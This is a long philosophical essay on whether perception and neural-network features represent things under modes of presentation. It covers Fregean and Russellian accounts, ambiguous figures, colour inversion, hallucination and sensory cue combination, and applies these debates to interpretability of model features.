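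A feature's effects on output come closest to the required evidence. Suppose two features are active on the same passages about water, but one promotes everyday words and the other promotes chemical terms. Their effects can then tell them apart, and a researcher could reasonably label one "water" and the other "H2O", provided the labels are meant to record how the model uses each feature as well as what the feature refers to.

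## Does perception represent things under modes of presentation?

Philosophers have debated for decades whether perceptual experiences can represent the same thing in different ways, as the words "water" and "H2O" do. An experience is more like a network's feature than a sentence is, because it represents things without words that anybody has to understand. Like a feature, it can also be wrong, as when a white cube looks red under red light.

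The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares the content of an experience to the contents of a newspaper story rather than the contents of a bucket. On this view, stating an experience's content means stating the conditions under which the experience is accurate. Most participants in the debate over perceptual content assume that experiences have such conditions, though some philosophers hold that only the beliefs we form in response to experiences can be accurate or inaccurate.

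### Three kinds of content

On the possible-worlds view, when you see a red cube in front of you, the content of your experience is the set of possible worlds in which a red cube is in front of you. So two experiences have the same content if they are accurate in exactly the same worlds. But some experiences are of impossible scenes. M. C. Escher drew a staircase that seems to descend all the way round and back to its start. After you watch a waterfall, a still object can seem to move and yet stay where it is. No possible world matches either experience, so on this view both have the same content, the empty set, although they clearly represent different things.

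Russellian content solves this problem because it consists of objects and properties. If you see a cube c as red, the content of your experience is the pair [c, redness]. The staircase and the waterfall involve different properties, so their contents differ. Most Russellians about perception prefer a weaker version that leaves out the particular object. On this version, your experience represents only that something red and cubical is in front of you, so seeing one of two identical twins can have the same content as seeing the other.

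On the Fregean view, the content of perception consists of modes of presentation. In *The Representational Character of Experience*, Chalmers (2004) explains a mode of presentation as a condition that something must meet to be the thing represented. For the thought of Hesperus, the condition is roughly being the object usually visible at a certain point in the evening sky. Venus meets this condition, but another body might have met it instead.

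Many arguments for the Fregean view rely on a link between content and phenomenal character, which is what it is like to have an experience. Seeing a yellow square differs from seeing an orange circle in both phenomenal character and content. Representationalists hold that any two experiences that differ in phenomenal character also differ in content. If they are right, two experiences that differ in phenomenal character but represent the same objects and properties must have contents finer than Russellian ones.

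### The square and the diamond

A square turned by 45 degrees usually looks like a diamond. The physicist Ernst Mach described this effect in the late nineteenth century. Orientation is only one influence, since a tilted square can still look like a square in suitable surroundings, and its look can switch while the figure stays still. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, takes the example to show that content includes ways of perceiving things:

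1. Someone can see the same figure first as a square and then as a regular diamond (a diamond with four right angles), and the two experiences differ.
2. Being a square and being a regular diamond are the same shape, so both experiences attribute the same shape to the figure.
3. The difference between the experiences is a difference in what they represent.
4. Therefore, an experience's content includes the way in which it presents a shape as well as the shape itself.

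The claim that the difference is one of content needs support, because not every "way" of thinking about something is part of what we think. You can think about next Thursday with trepidation, but the trepidation does not help determine which day you are thinking about. Peacocke argues that the way you see a shape does help determine which shape your experience attributes to the figure. He also gives the example of a pianist playing middle C and the F sharp above it together. A listener can hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, even without knowing either term.

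A Russellian can reply that the experiences represent different properties in addition to the shape. *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience* (Macpherson 2006) attributes such an account to Peacocke, who proposed it in 1992. A square is symmetrical about the lines that bisect its sides and about the lines that bisect its angles. Perhaps we represent the first symmetry when we see it as a square, and the second when we see it as a diamond. The two symmetries are different properties, since an oblong has only the first and an ordinary diamond has only the second. The musical example allows a similar reply, because the listener may represent two different relations between the notes and a key.

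Psychologists have some evidence that symmetry matters to how people perceive squares. *Tachistoscopic construction of four orientations of a square*, a study of how people perceive very brief displays, reports patterns of fragmentation that fitted an explanation based on the vertical axis of symmetry better than one based on a preference for lines at certain angles. The vertical axis bisects two sides of an upright square but two angles of a tilted one.

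Macpherson uses Mach's figure against representationalism itself, and argues that symmetry doesn't explain the switch. You can concentrate on a square's diagonal symmetry and still see it as a square, so your experience can represent both symmetries without becoming an experience of a diamond. The two symmetries are also compatible, so they don't explain why the switch is sudden. In the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, by contrast, the same edge can look nearer or farther away, but it can't be both. Macpherson also shows a lopsided four-sided figure that can look like either a kite or a distorted square, although it has no symmetry.

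Russellians could appeal to other properties. The psychologists Ferrante, Gerbino and Rock found that people judge right angles accurately when the lines are close to horizontal and vertical, but not when the angle is tilted. So perhaps we represent right angles only when we see the figure as a square. Macpherson accepts that this could explain Mach's figure, but points to a parallelogram that can also look like a diamond and has no angles close to 90 degrees.

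A more general proposal is that the viewer imposes axes on the figure, with a top, a bottom, a left and a right. An angle points to the top in one experience, and two sides run parallel to the vertical axis in the other. Macpherson objects that we should then be able to make a tilted letter A switch too, which we can't. Part of the answer may be an observation that Macpherson takes from the psychologist Stephen Palmer. An A has one good axis, whereas a square has several equally good ones, so the visual system has a choice only with the square. But a regular octagon has eight equally good axes and doesn't switch, so the explanation is incomplete. Orlandi's *Ambiguous figures and representationalism* also defends the view that such switches involve a change in content.

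The proposal about axes raises a further difficulty for Russellians. If a property is part of an experience's content, the experience should be wrong when the figure lacks that property. An experience can be wrong about whether a figure has a right angle, but it is much less clear how it could be wrong about which corner is the top if the top is whichever corner the viewer treats as the top. The axes then look more like a way of representing the figure than a property of the figure. The right-angle proposal is therefore the better Russellian explanation of Mach's square, although it doesn't cover every ambiguous figure.

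### Colour inversion

The encyclopedia describes two imaginary people, Nonvert and Invert. Nonvert has ordinary colour vision. Invert has the kind of experience when seeing green things that Nonvert has when seeing red things, and vice versa. Both call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", and each can tell the two colours apart. Their experiences have always varied reliably with the colours around them, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them sees colours correctly.

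Chalmers argues from such cases to Fregean content:

1. Colour experiences attribute colours to objects.
2. Colours are intrinsic properties of objects, such as the way a surface reflects light.
3. Two people can have experiences that are exactly alike and accurate, although the objects they see differ in these intrinsic properties.
4. So experiences that are exactly alike can attribute different properties.
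5. Experiences that are exactly alike nevertheless share some content.
6. Therefore, the shared content does not consist of the properties that the experiences attribute.

Chalmers suggests that the shared content is a mode of presentation, roughly "the property that normally causes experiences of this kind in me". If we call the kind of experience that Nonvert has on seeing tomatoes "reddish", and the kind that Nonvert has on seeing grass "greenish", the proposal gives these results:

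| Case | Experience | Property represented | Mode of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonvert sees a tomato | Reddish | Red | The normal cause of reddish experiences in me |
| Invert sees a tomato | Greenish | Red | The normal cause of greenish experiences in me |
| Invert sees grass | Reddish | Green | The normal cause of reddish experiences in me |

When Nonvert looks at a tomato and Invert looks at grass, their experiences share a mode of presentation but represent different colours. When both look at a tomato, their experiences represent the same colour under different modes. Brad Thompson defended a similar Fregean view in a 2003 dissertation and extended it to spatial properties.

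The proposal departs from Frege, who held that the sense of an expression determines its reference. Here the same mode of presentation picks out red for one person and green for another, so the reference also depends on who is having the experience. The description in words is a rough guide to the cases in which we would judge the experience accurate. Chalmers doesn't claim that perceivers think about causes whenever they see a colour.

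One Russellian reply is that the two reddish experiences both represent some other property. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed that colour experiences represent "appearance properties", such as a disposition to cause experiences of a certain kind. Chalmers asks whose experiences these are. If Nonvert's experience attributes a disposition to cause reddish experiences in Nonvert, and Invert's experience attributes a disposition to cause them in Invert, the two experiences attribute different properties. If the disposition is to cause reddish experiences in some creature under some circumstances, everything has it, and no reddish experience could be wrong. Shoemaker's proposal also implies that a tomato looks to have two properties connected with colour, redness and an appearance property, while on the Fregean view it just looks red.

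Russellians can also object that modes of presentation are hard to find in experience. When we attend to what it is like to see a tomato, we seem to find only the tomato's colour and shape. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Chalmers replies that we should expect modes of presentation to be transparent. When we reflect on the thought that Hesperus is bright, we think about Hesperus rather than the way the thought presents it.

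Other Russellians reject the case as described. Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan hold that what an experience is like depends on the perceiver's surroundings or history as well as their internal state. If so, Nonvert and Invert may not have matching experiences. Chalmers objects that a person who moved to a different environment could go through a period in which a state represented neither red nor green determinately, and that it is hard to imagine what the experience would be like then. Macpherson's *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* (2005) concludes that anyone who thinks the contents of both experience and belief depend on the environment should give up representationalism. They could then say that Nonvert and Invert have experiences with the same content but a different feel.

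Chalmers later gave Russellian content a larger role. *Perception and the Fall from Eden* argues that, at some level, perception represents a world of perfect colours and shapes, which objects do not have but which serve as a kind of ideal. According to the encyclopedia, this content is Russellian, and Chalmers holds that it perfectly reflects what experience is like, while the Fregean content does so only imperfectly. So on Chalmers's later view, a complete account of colour experience needs more than modes of presentation.

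### Hallucination

Schellenberg (2019), in *Fregean Particularism*, begins with two train journeys. On Monday a passenger sees a deer named Frederik, and on Tuesday a different deer, Ferdinand, who looks exactly the same. The passenger could also have had an experience just like these with no deer there at all. Schellenberg wants an account of content that respects both the similarity of these experiences and the difference between their objects:

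1. Seeing Frederik, seeing Ferdinand and hallucinating a deer can be exactly alike for the person.
2. Something in the content of these experiences explains why they are alike.
3. When a person sees a particular thing, that thing makes a difference to the content of the experience.
4. Russellian contents do not meet both requirements.
5. Therefore, perceptual content consists of modes of presentation that depend partly on the particular thing seen, if there is one.

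The weaker kind of Russellian content, that there is a deer out there, is the same in all three cases and so doesn't reflect the difference between Frederik and Ferdinand. The stronger kind includes the deer itself, but in a hallucination there is no deer to include. Hallucinations affect what people do, which counts against saying that they have no content. Someone who hallucinates a cup may reach for it. Schellenberg also borrows Gilbert Harman's example of Ponce de León, who searched Florida for the fountain of youth. The fountain didn't exist, but he was looking for a fountain, not an idea in his mind.

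Schellenberg's solution relies on perceptual capacities, which are abilities to single out things of some kind. M is the mode of presentation that comes from using a capacity to single out cups, and N is one that comes from using a capacity to single out instances of white. Seeing a white cup a, with its particular whiteness w, has the content ⟨M(a), N(w)⟩. Seeing an identical cup b, with whiteness v, has the content ⟨M(b), N(v)⟩. In a hallucination, the person uses the same capacities but singles out nothing, so the content ⟨M(_), N(_)⟩ has gaps. If the person sees cup a, which looks white but isn't, the content is ⟨M(a), N(_)⟩. The experiences are alike because the person uses the same capacities in each, but their contents differ in what those capacities single out, if anything.

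Russellians can also use gaps, by saying that seeing a white cup has the content ⟨a, whiteness⟩ and hallucinating one has the content ⟨_, whiteness⟩. Schellenberg objects that this gives a hallucination too little structure. If you hallucinate a green dragon playing a red piano, the content has several gaps and nothing to distinguish them. But a Russellian could number the gaps, attach greenness and being a dragon to gap 1, attach redness and being a piano to gap 2, and add that 1 is playing 2. Schellenberg's other objection is harder to avoid. Someone might hallucinate a shade that no object has ever had. The Russellian must then accept that this shade exists as a property without any instances, and explain how a person can be aware of it through the senses. Some philosophers accept such properties, so the strength of this objection depends on a wider dispute in metaphysics.

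One can also deny that the object seen is part of the content. On this view, the passenger's experiences of Frederik and Ferdinand have the same content and differ only in which deer the light came from. This view and Schellenberg's disagree about some hallucinations. Suppose you hallucinate an apple, and there happens to be an apple of exactly that kind in the place where you seem to see one, hidden behind a wall. If the content is just that there is such an apple in that place, your hallucination is accurate. On Schellenberg's view, the hallucination's content has gaps and cannot be accurate. Intuitions about this case differ, and Chalmers leaves both options open.

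Even if Schellenberg is right, her argument gives limited support to the idea that a single property can appear under several modes of presentation. It starts from cases where different objects look alike or where there is no object, whereas Mach's figure is a single shape that looks two ways. Chalmers's modes of presentation also differ from Schellenberg's, because his are general conditions that would be the same whichever deer was there.

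### More shades than concepts

Philosophers also use "fine-grained" in a separate debate about perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans observed that we can distinguish far more shades of colour than we have concepts for. You may see that two paint samples differ slightly when they are side by side, but be unable to tell which is which the next day. If having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognise it again, you can see both shades without having concepts for them. Evans concluded that perception has nonconceptual content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* defines this as content that someone's mental state can have even if they lack the concepts needed to specify it.

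John McDowell replied that we do have a concept for every shade we see, at least while we are looking at it, because we can think of it as "that shade". Peacocke objected that such concepts draw too many distinctions. "That shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are different concepts, but people who would use different ones may see the colour in exactly the same way. Peacocke added that we can experience a property before we have the general concept of it. Someone who has no concept of timbre may hear a clarinet and think "That's beautiful", meaning its timbre.

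Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* (1998), criticizes both sides. Kelly doubts that everyone sees the scarlet the same way whatever concepts they have, because an interior decorator who knows hundreds of colours may see it differently from the rest of us. Even if everyone sees it the same way, McDowell can still say that "that shade" describes what they have in common. Peacocke tries to block this reply by describing people who lack the concept of a shade, but Kelly answers that anyone who understands "red" must know that it refers to a colour.

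Kelly objects to McDowell that "that shade" draws too few distinctions. An office wall that is partly in shadow can look uniformly white, yet the shadowed part still looks different from the rest. "That colour" picks out the same white in both places, so it misses the difference. Kelly also cites Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that the blue of a woollen carpet would not be the same blue if it were not a "woolly blue". Kelly concludes that the content of perception is nonconceptual because it depends on the object and the circumstances in which we see it.

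Evans's argument concerns how determinate a content is. Two slightly different shades of scarlet are different properties, and a surface can have one without the other. A Russellian can therefore say that your experience represents exactly scarlet number 27, even if you have no concept of that shade. "Scarlet number 27" and "scarlet" differ in generality, one of the three differences of grain, as "water" and "liquid" do. Neither label specifies a mode of presentation. The debate about concepts also concerns what a perceiver must be able to think, and someone could hold that perceptual content is entirely nonconceptual without accepting modes of presentation.

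Peacocke uses "fine-grained" for both issues, which makes them easy to confuse. In Kelly's example of the wall, unlike in Evans's example, the colour stays the same while its look changes. A Fregean can say experience represents the same white under two modes of presentation. A Russellian can say it represents two properties of the wall, its colour and how well lit it is. The Russellian explanation seems better here, because we can be wrong about the lighting. If someone had painted a faint grey patch that looked like a shadow, our experience would misrepresent both the lighting and the colour.

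### Arguments that do not depend on what experience is like

Researchers who label a feature cannot tell whether the network experiences anything when it is in the corresponding state, so arguments about what experiences are like don't bear directly on the content of features. Colour inversion is the clearest example. Nonvert and Invert are said to share content because their experiences are alike, and Chalmers's modes of presentation even mention those experiences. If two image classifiers had identical weights but one had a camera that swapped red and green, the same direction would track red in one and green in the other. "Whatever normally activates this direction" would describe what it tracks in both. But without a shared experience to explain, this description could simply reflect a fact about the vehicle.

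Part of Schellenberg's argument doesn't depend on experience. When someone reaches for a hallucinated cup, we need the content of the hallucination to explain the action. Similarly, if a feature for dogs becomes active on a picture of a rug and the network answers "dog", we explain the error by saying that the feature represented a dog. This is a good reason to attribute content even when the object is missing, but not to attribute a mode of presentation, because the property of being a dog is enough to explain the error.

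Mach's figure also affects behaviour. Macpherson cites experiments by Rock and Wiser in which people had difficulty recognising certain shapes after a change of orientation. A network could have the same difficulty, but that would not show that it represents one shape in two ways. If one feature is active on upright squares and another on tilted ones, they represent squares at different orientations, which are different properties. A closer counterpart to the human case would be two features that are active on exactly the same squares but affect later layers differently. We would then have to test both features on oblongs and ordinary diamonds, in case they represent different symmetries. If both were still active on the same shapes, the dispute between Fregeans and Russellians over the two water features would arise again.

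Macpherson points out that theories that explain a state's content by its causes or selected functions cannot distinguish representing something as a square from representing it as a regular diamond, just as they cannot distinguish representing something as water from representing it as H2O. Anything that causes a state by being a square also causes it by being a regular diamond, and detecting either brings the same benefits. So these theories cannot account for modes of presentation unless they also consider how the system uses the state.

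Chalmers describes one such use, in which people who learn that no object is causing an experience normally conclude that the experience is inaccurate. He takes judgements of this kind to be part of the experience's role in reasoning, and its Fregean content to reflect that role. A system could reason this way even without having experiences. Michael Rescorla argues from how perceptual systems combine sensory cues. His argument relies even less on what it is like to perceive, because it concerns the computations that make perception accurate.

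## Does combining sensory cues require two representations of one property?

When you look at a cup as you pick it up, you get information about its height from both sight and touch. The two sources seldom agree exactly, but you normally perceive a single height. Psychologists call such sources cues, and they have precise mathematical models of how people combine them. Rescorla (2018), in *Perceptual Co-Reference*, argues from these models that perception represents the same size under different modes of presentation.

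### Judging a height by sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the heights of virtual bars, which averaged 55 mm. Participants saw each bar as dots that stood out in depth from a background. They felt it with a finger and thumb, through devices that pushed back where the bar's edges should be, while a mirror hid their hand. On each trial they encountered two bars in turn, for a second each, and said which was taller. To make sight less reliable, the researchers moved the dots nearer or farther at random, with four levels of this noise.

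They first tested each sense alone, measuring the difference in height at which people picked the taller bar 84% of the time. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For sight, it rose from 4% without noise to 20% at the highest noise level. So sight was about twice as precise as touch without noise, and less than half as precise with the most noise.

Participants then saw and felt the bars at the same time. In one bar of each pair, the seen and felt heights could differ by up to 6 mm, and no participant noticed. The researchers looked for the ordinary bar, with the same seen and felt height, that seemed equally tall. For example, if a bar that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall matched an ordinary bar of 57 mm, sight had a weight of 5/6 and touch 1/6.

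Ernst and Banks compared these weights with a rule that weights each cue by the inverse of its variance. The variance σ² is the square of the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely a sense's estimates scatter when the true height stays the same. The rule is:

combined estimate = w₁ × (estimate from sight) + w₂ × (estimate from touch)

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

Suppose sight gives 55 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and touch gives 50 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The variances are 4 and 16, and their inverses are 0.25 and 0.0625. Sight therefore has a weight of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8, and touch has a weight of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 mm. Its variance is 1/0.3125 = 3.2, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 mm, slightly less than the 2 mm for sight alone.

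According to Landy, Banks and Knill's *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, this is the most precise unbiased estimate available if neither sense is biased and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

Given the thresholds for each sense alone, the rule predicts a weight on sight of about 0.82 without noise and about 0.15 at the highest noise level. The weights Ernst and Banks observed were close to these predictions. People were also more precise with both senses than with either one alone, by about the predicted amount. Because the noise level changed randomly from trial to trial, the perceptual system must have set the weights during the one second that each bar was presented.

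### From one size to two representations

Rescorla concludes that the perceptual system has two representations of a given size, one linked with vision and the other with touch. Both refer to the same size but present it differently, so an explanation of perception that mentions only the size would leave out how it is presented.

| Case | Sight | Touch | Weight on sight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
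| Original example | 55 mm (σ = 2) | 50 mm (σ = 4) | 0.8 | 54 mm |
| Sizes swapped | 50 mm (σ = 2) | 55 mm (σ = 4) | 0.8 | 51 mm |
| Noisy sight | 55 mm (σ = 8) | 50 mm (σ = 4) | 0.2 | 51 mm |

If sight and touch swap estimates, the perceptual system still attributes 50 mm and 55 mm to the same bar, but the combined estimate changes by 3 mm. We therefore can't predict the combined estimate from a list of the sizes the system represents. An estimate of 50 mm has four times as much influence when it comes from sight as from touch, although it stands for the same size either way. The two estimates are like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for Frege's astronomer, which both refer to Venus but play different roles in his reasoning.

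Since nothing here depends on conscious experience, the argument would apply equally to a robot that combined a camera with a pressure sensor.

When sight is noisy, the combined estimate is 51 mm instead of 54 mm, even though each sense gives the same size as in the original example. So the system must also respond to how noisy each estimate is, and the sense matters less directly than the swap suggests.

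### States that track noise

Kowalsky (2020), in *Confidence and Objective Probability Signaling in Perceptual Systems*, a philosophy dissertation at UCLA, shows why the estimates alone don't explain this shift. Noise makes the visual estimates scatter more widely, so values that were rare become common, but that doesn't explain why the average moves towards touch.

When a bar looks 55 mm tall and feels 45 mm tall, and sight and touch are equally precise, the combined estimates average 50 mm. Adding visual noise moves that average towards 45 mm and makes visual estimates of 52 mm much more common. If those visual estimates caused the shift, a visual estimate of 52 mm would have to move the combined estimate towards the touch estimate whenever it occurred. But when a bar looks 52 mm tall and feels 45 mm tall, and the two senses are again equally precise, visual estimates of 52 mm are typical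 and the combined estimates average halfway between 45 and 52 mm. The same pair of visual and touch estimates must therefore lead to different combined estimates at different noise levels.

Kowalsky infers that the system has further states that track noise. Combination then has four inputs: a size estimate and a noise-tracking state from each sense. Each noise-tracking state pulls the result towards its own sense's estimate, but the result also depends on the pull from the other sense.

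In this experiment, the visual system could estimate the noise from the dots, which scatter more widely around the bar's surface when the noise is high. Kowalsky rejects the alternative that the visual system makes many estimates of the height on each trial and measures their spread. Measuring the spread reliably would take so many estimates that their average would be far more precise than people's judgements were.

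Kowalsky then suggests that noise-tracking states are kinds of modes of presentation, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. Burge distinguishes modes very finely, so that perception presents the same shade of colour differently in different lighting. Similarly, scattered dots would present a height of 55 mm differently from neatly aligned ones. These modes would be enormously numerous, and each noise-tracking state would be a group of them that have the same effect on how cues are combined. Because such modes can change from one trial to the next within a single sense, they account for the case of noisy sight, which a simple distinction between visual and tactile representations does not.

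However, Kowalsky grants that the states that track noise could be separate from the size estimates they accompany. The experiment gives no reason to prefer modes of presentation. In Kowalsky's model, the exact arrangement of the dots carries no information about the bar's height beyond the estimate and the noise level. The estimate and the noise level therefore provide the whole explanation, and they could explain just as much if they were two separate states.

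### Size, uncertainty or vehicle

Averaging makes sense only for estimates of the same quantity. You can improve a measurement of your height by averaging it with another measurement of your height, but not with a measurement of your weight. This is a problem for a Russellian who describes the difference between the two estimates by saying that they represent different properties, such as how tall the bar looks and how tall it feels. A Russellian can also describe the difference in other ways.

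Cues can represent different properties before they are combined. Landy and colleagues point out that hearing locates a sound relative to the head, while vision locates things relative to the retina. Before averaging the two locations, the perceptual system has to convert one of them, using an estimate of where the eyes are pointing. Rescorla's argument applies after this conversion, when both estimates concern the same property.

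A better Russellian reply appeals to uncertainty. The weighting rule uses only the values and variances of the estimates, not whether they come from sight or touch. Someone who knows that one estimate is 55 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and another is 50 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm, can calculate the combined estimate of 54 mm without knowing which one is visual. The same is true of every row of the table. If the perceptual system represents uncertainties as well as sizes, we can state the whole computation in terms of what it represents, without modes of presentation.

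It is less clear that the system represents uncertainty. Ernst and Banks describe a mechanism that never calculates a variance. Suppose each neuron in a visual group and a touch group responds most strongly to one height. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity in the visual group, and noise spreads the activity out. Multiplying the activity of the two groups, height by height, gives a new peak that lies closer to the sharper of the original two. Uncertainty affects the result through the spread of the activity, and whether that spread represents uncertainty depends on one's theory of content.

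Kowalsky holds that noise-tracking states have the function of signalling how likely an estimate is to be accurate, and that they amount to levels of confidence. On this view, the uncertainty need not be part of what an estimate represents, just as two people can have different levels of confidence in the same thing.

In his later book *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla discusses whether such degrees of confidence attach to sets of possible worlds, to physical magnitudes such as sizes, or to mental representations. He favours mental representations but says that scientific practice does not dictate the choice. If confidence attaches to sizes, "it is 55 mm tall" is a single hypothesis, whether the evidence comes from sight or touch. There can be two hypotheses about one size only if confidence attaches to mental representations, so the success of the models does not by itself establish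 that there are modes of presentation.

The sizes and uncertainties represented still do not fully determine the combined estimate, which also depends on how many independent estimates there are. Suppose that sight and touch both give 55 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The combined estimate is 55 mm with a standard deviation of about 2.8 mm. With touch alone, the standard deviation would remain 4 mm. The system therefore has to count sight and touch as two estimates, even when they give the same size and uncertainty.

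Combining cues in this way requires two representations of one property, in the sense of two vehicles. It does not follow that there are two modes of presentation, because two vehicles can have exactly the same content. A Russellian can therefore accept all the vehicles that the computation requires. Whether this reply works in general is a wider question.

Fregeans have a stronger case if the system treats the estimates differently for reasons other than their precision. Suppose you put on glasses that magnify everything slightly, and your perceptual system learns to correct for them. The correction should apply to visual estimates of 55 mm but not to tactile ones, even if the two are equally precise. The system might also treat the estimates differently if they conflicted sharply. The seen and felt heights in the experiment never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks expect that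 people might disregard one sense if the conflict were much larger. A perceptual system could then treat one bar as two, as the astronomer did with Venus. Such cases would show that an estimate's link to a particular sense has lasting effects on how the system uses it, though a Russellian would still attribute those effects to the vehicles.

### Whether separate estimates exist at all

Sight and touch clearly each yield an estimate when only that sense is available. When both are available, the perceptual system might compute a single height directly from the signals in the eye and hand. It would then behave as if it had averaged two estimates, even though it never formed them.

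The philosopher Ned Block raises a similar doubt about Bayesian models of the mind, on which the brain weighs evidence according to the laws of probability. One of his examples is an experiment on pea plants whose roots were divided between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level was constant in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and in the variable pot when they were scarce. Decision theory recommends the same choices, given suitable preferences, but nobody supposes that a pea plant represents probabilities. Rescorla replies that when a model explains a lot, we have reason to believe in the states it describes, as we do with subatomic particles in physics.

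More direct evidence comes from *Combining Sensory Information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002), which found that fusion is mandatory within a sense but not between senses. If people can still use what sight or touch alone indicates, separate estimates must survive in some form. This supports Rescorla's claim about sight and touch. He makes the same claim about different visual cues to depth, but the evidence is weaker there because people cannot separate those cues once they have combined them.

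In *Multisensory Integration and Sense Modalism*, Mandrigin doubts that Ernst and Banks's results show that the senses merge their information into a single experience. This doubt doesn't undermine Rescorla's argument, because if sight and touch influence each other without merging, there are still two representations of the bar's height.

### When people combine cues badly

Later experiments have not always matched the weighting rule. Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, asked 20 people whether the second of two flashes or bursts of noise was to the left or right of the first. They adjusted the difficulty for each person so that sight and hearing were about equally reliable. People were right 65% of the time by sight and 64% by hearing.

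When the two cues agreed, accuracy rose to 69%. This was better than each person's average across the two senses, but not reliably better than their better sense alone, which averaged 67%. Under the weighting rule, combining two equally precise cues should give a clear advantage over using either one. In a simpler scheme, probability summation, each sense has an independent chance of supplying a strong signal in the right direction, and the system doesn't need an estimate of either sense's precision. Probability summation fit the results better than the weighting rule did, but neither fit them well.

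The two schemes are hard to tell apart by accuracy alone. Arnold and colleagues calculate that if people are right 75% of the time with each sense, the weighting rule predicts about 83% accuracy with both, and probability summation predicts about 80%. The weights Ernst and Banks measured are stronger evidence for the weighting rule, because they shifted from sight towards touch as visual noise increased.

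Arnold and colleagues also tested conflicting cues, with the flash moving one way and the sound the other. People's answers agreed with sight 15 percentage points more often than with sound, although the two senses were equally reliable and answers should have agreed with each equally often. This preference was not reliably related to which sense the person was better at using.

The inference to two representations does not depend on good weighting. A system that always gave sight a weight of 0.6 would still need an estimate from each sense, and so would one that relied on whichever signal was stronger. The preference for sight helps Rescorla, because two equally precise estimates have different effects. The reply that only value and precision matter cannot explain this preference if "precision" means actual precision. It can if "precision" means the precision the perceptual system attributes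 to each estimate, and the system overestimates the precision of sight. It might do so because sight is usually the better guide to location.

These results are stronger evidence against the idea that one well-confirmed model covers perception in general, and that idea is part of the reason for taking the model's internal states seriously. Scarfe notes that many other computational frameworks could explain how people integrate cues. Landy and colleagues suspect that when people seem to do badly, it is usually because researchers have misdescribed the task or made it unnatural. Rescorla allows that perception may only approximate Bayesian inference. Both responses are reasonable for a single awkward result, but the model would be hard to refute if its defenders could always use them.

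### The same pattern in a network

A multimodal network takes in more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text. Suppose we give one a photograph of a table and a caption stating the table's height, then ask how tall the table is. To find a counterpart of sight and touch, we would first look for one state that tracks the height when the network has only the photograph, and another that tracks it when the network has only the caption. A single feature that responds to both text and images would not be enough, since it might correspond to the combined estimate.

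When the network has both inputs, both states should remain active and affect its answer. If we increase the photograph's estimate by 5 cm and the answer rises by 4 cm, the photograph has a weight of 0.8. Increasing the caption's estimate by 5 cm should then raise the answer by about 1 cm. If the network also weights the estimates by reliability, blurring the photograph should shift weight to the caption.

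We would also have to check that the two states represent the same property. The caption's state might represent the height stated in the caption rather than the table's actual height. One test is to tell the network that the caption is a joke. If the caption's state then keeps its value but stops affecting the answer, it probably represents the stated height.

We could separate uncertainty from mode of presentation by blurring the photograph until the network is equally accurate with either input alone, then swapping the two heights. If the answer changes, the network gives one source more weight for some reason other than its actual reliability. That reason might be a wrong estimate of reliability, which people may also have for sight, so we would look for states that track noise, set them equal and swap the heights again. If the answer still changed, neither the heights nor the network's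 estimates of reliability could explain the change, and only the dispute between Fregeans and Russellians would remain.

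## Can differences between vehicles replace modes of presentation?

The Russellian reply to Rescorla was that the perceptual system needs two vehicles for one height, but not two contents. If that reply works in every case, it gives an economical theory in which all content is referential. On this theory, a system that treats one thing as two has two vehicles for it, with different effects.

### Symbols in place of senses

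The best-known version of this theory comes from Fodor (1998), in *Concepts*. Fodor holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain, which form a "language of thought". Like written words, these symbols have a form as well as a meaning, and the operations respond only to the form. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, represents a concept in Fodor's sense as a pair:

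concept = ⟨what it refers to, type of symbol⟩

According to Fodor, a symbol refers to whatever it has the right lawlike connection with. No such connection can distinguish water from H2O, so the concepts of water and H2O have the same content. They are still two concepts, because they involve different symbols. Fodor keeps the phrase "mode of presentation" but applies it to the symbol.

One of Fodor's arguments for this change imagines that someone tells you that Jackson was a painter and that Pollock was a painter, and nothing else about either. You have the same information about both, yet you can sensibly wonder whether Jackson was Pollock. Fodor concludes that the two thoughts differ more in something like wording than in meaning. A Fregean could answer that you do have different information, since you know that one man is called "Jackson" and the other "Pollock".

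Suppose Superman is real, and Anna believes that Superman flies but denies that Clark Kent does. Let S and K be the two symbols she uses to think about him.

| Anna's belief | Symbols | Referential content |
|---|---|---|
| Superman flies | S FLIES | He flies |
| Clark Kent does not fly | NOT (K FLIES) | He does not fly |

The two contents contradict each other, but Anna has not reasoned badly. A system that responds only to form can detect a contradiction only when the same symbol appears in both beliefs. If Anna learns that Kent is Superman, she will start treating S and K as symbols for the same man and notice the contradiction.

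On this view, "Anna believes that Clark Kent flies" is true, because Anna believes of that man that he flies. It sounds false because we expect a report to help us predict what she will do, and this one would mislead us into expecting her to ask Clark Kent to fly her somewhere. Rupert (2008) argues in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* that our choice of name tracks which symbol the believer is using, even though we know nothing about the symbols.

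### Two directions for one substance

Two features in the kitchen model could work the same way. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1 that both represent water. Everyday descriptions activate u, and chemical ones activate v. A later layer that suggests drinks computes u·h from the model's activations h. When the model reads that a flask contains H2O, h = v, so u·h = 0 and the model doesn't suggest the flask. When it then reads that the flask contains water, h = u + v, so u·h = 1 and the model suggests the flask.

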